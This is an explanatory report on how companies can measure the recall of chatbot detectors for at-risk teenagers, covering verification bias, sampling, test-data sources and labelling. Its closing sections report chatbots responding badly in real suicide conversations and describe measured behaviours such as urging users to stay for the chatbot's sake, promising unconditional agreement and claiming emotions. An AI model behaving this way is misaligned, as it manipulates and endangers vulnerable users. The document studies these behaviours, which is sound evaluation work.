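A test on 545 at-risk teenagers can detect a large difference between two detectors, but not a small one. Suppose a company trains one detector with minors' conversations and another without them, then runs both on the same 545 teenagers. The first catches 38 teenagers that the second misses, and the second catches 11 that the first misses. The first therefore catches 27 more, a difference of five percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. That would support an argument under Adam's Law that the company needs minors' conversations. Detecting a loss of half a percentage point would take more than 10,000 cases if the detectors disagreed at the same rate.

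### Why reviewing flagged chats overstates recall

Reviewers who check 1,000 randomly chosen flags can measure a precision of 12% to within about two points, but they learn nothing about recall. In the example with a million weekly users, reviewers who read the conversations of all 11,335 flagged users would confirm 1,350 people at risk but find none of the 150 the detector missed. If the company counted only the cases it knew about, it would report a recall of 100%.

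The same problem affects medical screening, where it is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. But if these patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the true recall is about 57%.

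This correction is fragile when reviewers find few missed cases. With two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%, so a single patient changes the answer by ten points. Chatbot companies are in a worse position because missed users are so rare, about one in 6,600 unflagged users. Suppose reviewers check every flagged user and also 10,000 unflagged users picked at random, which takes more than 800 hours for the unflagged users alone:

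| Missed users found | Chance of finding this many | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 93% |
| 2 | 25% | 87% |
| 3 | 13% | 82% |
| 4 or more | 7% | 77% or lower |

The true recall is 90% in every row. To estimate it to within about three points, reviewers would need to find about 35 missed users, which means checking some 230,000 unflagged users. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) propose newer corrections designed to give steadier estimates, but no correction can substitute for finding the missed cases.

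### Looking where misses are most likely

Reviewers can save work by checking a larger share of the unflagged users who scored just below the threshold than of those who scored lower. They then weight the results so that each user from a lightly sampled group represents more people than each user from a heavily sampled group.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared two ways of sampling paragraphs to estimate the recall of a model that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of talks with firms. With 600 labelled paragraphs, random sampling gave estimates with a typical error of 3.4 percentage points. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of the model's scores reduced the error to 1.4 points.

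Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided cases into score bands and favored likely errors when sampling within each band. On handwritten digits, the average squared error of their estimates was about a ninth of that from random sampling. The gains were usually much smaller, and on a breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by the model's scores alone did slightly worse than choosing at random. They measured overall error rates on tables and images, so their results don't show how much reading a company would save when measuring recall on text.

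The savings depend on the detector scoring the people it misses higher than most other unflagged users. Suppose 120 of the 150 missed users are in the 1% of unflagged users with the highest scores. If reviewers checked 3,000 people in that group, they would find about 36 of the 120. The other 30 missed users are among roughly 979,000 users whom the detector scored as clearly safe. If reviewers checked 3,000 of those, they would probably find nobody and estimate recall at 92%. If they found one, that person would count as 326 people in the estimate, which would drop to 75%.

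Teenagers who hide their distress are likely to be in the second group. A company could use a different, larger model to choose whose conversations to check, because that model may flag people the detector rates as safe.

### Where can test conversations come from?

A good test set includes the people a detector misses, so the detector should have no influence on who gets in. By that standard, the available sources compare as follows:

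| Source | Does the detector influence who gets in? | Who is likely to be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | No | Anyone who writes in a way the authors didn't imagine |
| Feedback button | Somewhat, if a banner prompts feedback | Teenagers who want nobody to read the chat |
| Donation | No | Families who refuse |
| Random review before deletion | No | Minors registered as adults |
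| Families and helplines | Yes, if a banner sends people to the helpline | Teenagers who tell nobody |
| Adults' conversations | Depends on how the company collects them | All minors |

A company can produce 545 synthetic cases in an afternoon. These cases are useful for checking that a new version of the detector still recognises what the old one did, or for testing pairs of conversations in which the same words are a joke in one and a disclosure in the other. But recall on a synthetic test measures only the share of imagined distress that the detector catches. Asking people to play the patients, as MindGuard's developers did, makes the test more realistic but produces few cases.

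It is also not enough for synthetic conversations to look realistic. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that real and synthetic therapy dialogues had almost the same readability scores, 89.2 and 88.1, but differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress.

Donated conversations are the best source for a first test. Giving 545 at-risk teenagers $50 gift cards would cost about $27,000, plus the cost of recruiting them, perhaps through clinics. Selection bias could still make recall look too high, as in the earlier example.

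*From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* describes a way for young people to do some of the checking. They upload their messages to the MOSafely website, where detectors label possible sexual solicitation and bullying. The young people then correct the labels and add context. A chatbot company could offer something similar and keep only the number of corrections. This would work less well for grooming, since victims often trust their abusers.

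In a short-lived review, a company picks minors at random, has readers label their recent conversations within a few days, records the totals and deletes the text. Reviewing 363,000 users over a year would mean about 7,000 a week and 15 full-time readers, which a large company could afford. The main advantage of this source, and the strongest objection to it, is that it includes minors whose families would refuse, which no other source in the table does. More than 99% of the people whose conversations the readers saw would be in no danger, and the review would still be a secondary use that needs a legal justification. The company would also have to run any new version of the detector on the conversations before deleting them.

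Helplines know about some teenagers whom the detector missed, but estimating recall from their cases can be misleading too. Suppose the detector flags 1,350 of 1,500 at-risk users, which is a recall of 90%. If 10% of the flagged users contact a helpline because they saw the banner, and 5% of the missed users contact one without seeing it, the helpline would hear from 135 flagged users and seven or eight missed ones. Recall would then seem to be about 95%. Leaving out everyone who came through the banner could make recall seem too low, because some of them would have called anyway. Reports from families can prove that the detector failed in a particular case, but not how often it fails, because there is no total to compare them with.

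### What did Anthropic learn from shared conversations?

Besides its synthetic tests, Anthropic tested Claude on real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users had shared anonymously through the feedback button. Anthropic gave each model a conversation that an older model had begun and had it continue from the middle, as though the earlier replies were its own. This is a hard test, because the older model had sometimes responded badly and a language model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have written already. The figures are the share of cases in which Anthropic judged the model's behaviour appropriate:

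| Model | Single synthetic messages with clear risk | Longer test conversations | Real conversations, continued midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models look almost equally good on single synthetic messages, but on real conversations Opus 4.1 failed nearly two times in three and Opus 4.5 about one time in eleven. A company that relied on the easy synthetic test would have missed most of that difference. The real test was also harder by design, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using real conversations.

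These figures measure Claude's replies, not the separate detector that triggers the helpline banner. Anthropic could run that detector on the same shared conversations and publish the percentage it flags. But the result would describe people who chose to press a feedback button on a service that requires users to be adults.

### Do detectors built on adults' or public text work for teenagers?

A company could test its detector on adults, who can consent for themselves, and assume that it works about as well for teenagers. The closest evidence on whether that is safe concerns harassment. Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, used Instagram messages donated by 26 people aged 12 to 18, some of whom had risk factors for suicide. Their test set had 7,525 messages that the adolescents had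 received, 40 of which were harassment. They compared two detectors trained on public text with a general-purpose language model that also read the 50 messages before each one:

| Detector | Harassing messages found, out of 40 | Recall | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-BERT, a widely used filter | 13 | 33% | 135 | 9% |
| Thirty models voting, trained on public datasets | 16 | 40% | 82 | 16% |
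| Llama 4 Scout, checking its own answer | 24 | 60% | 109 | 18% |

The detectors trained on public text missed most of the harassment. Llama did better, catching 24 of the 40 harassing messages (60%). In the ones it missed, the insult was often indirect or the target was clear only from the conversation. The 60% is probably too high, because Lu and colleagues refined Llama's instructions using results on the same labelled messages. It also has a margin of error of about 15 points, because there were only 40 cases.

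These results are a good reason not to assume that a detector that works on public posts will also work on teenagers' private messages. Nobody ran the same detectors on adults' private messages, so it's unclear whether the problem was the writers' age or the private setting.

In the *YouthSafe* study, Yu and colleagues tested general-purpose filters on conversations between young people and chatbots, most of them synthetic. OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter for outside developers, found only 5% of the risky exchanges at its normal settings, though 91% of those it flagged were risky. Llama Guard 3 found 8%. Aegis, the best of the general filters, found 66% when given the researchers' list of youth risks, compared with 89% for YouthSafe, the detector they had trained. In a category that combined self-harm, grooming and other mental health risks, three of the general filters found less than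 16% of cases, while Aegis found 75% and YouthSafe 88%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the general filters. The test included risks such as emotional over-reliance and bad relationship advice, which most of them were never meant to catch, while *YouthSafe* was trained on examples of these risks. The general filters' high precision and very low recall also suggest that a lower threshold would help them catch more. Still, the results show that a company shouldn't assume a filter designed for the general public protects teenagers.

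Another weakness of public posts as test data is that researchers usually find them by searching for particular words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SuiChat-CN*, used a list of 3,508 explicit and coded expressions to collect 13,312 stretches of conversation about suicide from Chinese Telegram groups. Of the high-risk stretches they analysed, 37.6% contained only coded expressions, so a detector that looked for plain statements would miss many of them. But someone who used none of the listed expressions could not trigger the collection of a stretch, so a test on this collection can't measure how often a detector misses such people. The users' ages are also unknown.

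None of these studies tested the same self-harm detector on both adults' and teenagers' chatbot conversations. A company that has adults' consent could run this test with a few hundred donated cases from teenagers. If recall were about the same in both groups, the company could use adults' conversations for routine checks and repeat the test on teenagers' conversations once or twice a year.

### Can readers tell who is at risk?

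All these tests depend on people to decide which conversations show real risk, and those people often disagree. In the harassment study, two young adults labelled each message after seeing the ten messages before it. They agreed on 97.2% of the messages, but nearly all the messages were harmless, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored only 0.11. A third person settled their disagreements, which covered roughly 400 of the 14,604 messages. Since the test contained only 40 harassing messages, a different third person could have changed every detector's recall considerably.

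Adults may also overlook what hurts young people. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to mark hurtful messages, and kept the 5,092 that adults had judged harmless. In a test that mixed such messages with harmless ones, five large language models given simple instructions were right 50% to 64% of the time. A smaller model that flagged almost everything was right 57% of the time. The best large model most often missed short messages with implied sarcasm. Training one of the models on the young people's labels raised its accuracy from 64% to 73%.

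Li and colleagues' study suggests that a test of an abuse detector should use labels from young people as well as adults. Participants were particularly likely to rate hurtful remarks from family members as high risk, and an adult reader might take those remarks for ordinary parental criticism. The researchers collected only messages on which the generations disagreed, so the study doesn't show how common such disagreements are. Only five of the participants were under 16.

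Some distress may not be visible to any reader. Ding and colleagues had ten language models predict how 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts would answer questionnaires, using their Instagram messages from the previous month. The models did best on things that messages show directly. The correlation between predictions and answers reached 0.38 for how often participants discussed mental health or self-harm online, but was close to zero or negative for how supported they felt and whether they felt they belonged.

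Human readers might do better than these models, but they too can't always tell how a teenager feels from what she writes. Recall here depends on a reader's judgement, so a teenager who shows no sign of distress in her conversations isn't counted as a missed case, however much danger she is in.

### Scoring the chatbot's replies instead

A company can avoid some of these problems by studying what the chatbot writes instead of what the child writes. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a study from Microsoft, built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that could harm users psychologically. Four involve the chatbot claiming to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the others, it:

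- urges the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake
- presents itself as better than human company
- promises to agree with the user no matter what
- helps the user invade somebody's privacy

One affectionate reply may do no harm, but hundreds could make a lonely person dependent, and the effect varies from user to user. Akpinar and colleagues therefore measure the behaviour, which anyone can see in the text, and leave the question of whether it harmed anyone to other studies.

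Software generated up to 1,000 prompts and scenarios for each behaviour, and several chatbots produced 47,062 replies. A language model then judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority judgement became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One person independently labelled a selection of the replies and agreed with the model on 92.4% of the labels.

The best detector worked in two steps. A small model picked out suspicious replies, and a large language model confirmed or rejected them. On replies that the person had labelled, the detector's precision averaged 86% and its recall 76% across the eight behaviours. The large model alone had a precision of 80% and a recall of 78%, but it had to process every reply. On about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the two-step detector needed 97% fewer calls to the large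 model.

The behaviours also tended to repeat in consecutive replies. In 705 conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion, a behaviour that had just appeared was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next reply. A company could look for this repetition to spot conversations that are going wrong, though nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm.

In the real conversations, Akpinar and colleagues checked only replies that their detectors had flagged, so they could estimate precision but not recall. The 76% comes from synthetic prompts designed to provoke the behaviours. Those prompts also left out explicit role-play, although teenagers often role-play with chatbot characters. On conversations from the companion chatbot Replika, the large model flagged 27% of replies as claims to have a body. Most of these contained role-play stage directions, and it isn't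 clear whether the model was right to flag them.

The larger limitation for child protection is that these detectors don't look for signs of risk in the user's words. Suppose a girl writes that everyone would have an easier time without her, and the chatbot answers with a cheerful tip about her essay. That is a very bad answer, but the detector wouldn't flag it because it shows none of the eight behaviours. Replies can also reveal nearly as much as the user's messages. "I'm sorry that your stepfather hits you" repeats what a child has disclosed, so a company that keeps only the chatbot's replies is still keeping the disclosure.

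The chatbot's replies could still help a company find cases that its self-harm detector misses. The chatbot is usually a much larger model than the detector and has read the whole conversation. If it suggests a helpline while the detector scores the conversation as safe, one of them is probably wrong, and a reviewer could start with those conversations instead of a random sample. The reviewer would find some of the 150 missed users with far less reading, but not those whose distress the chatbot also missed.
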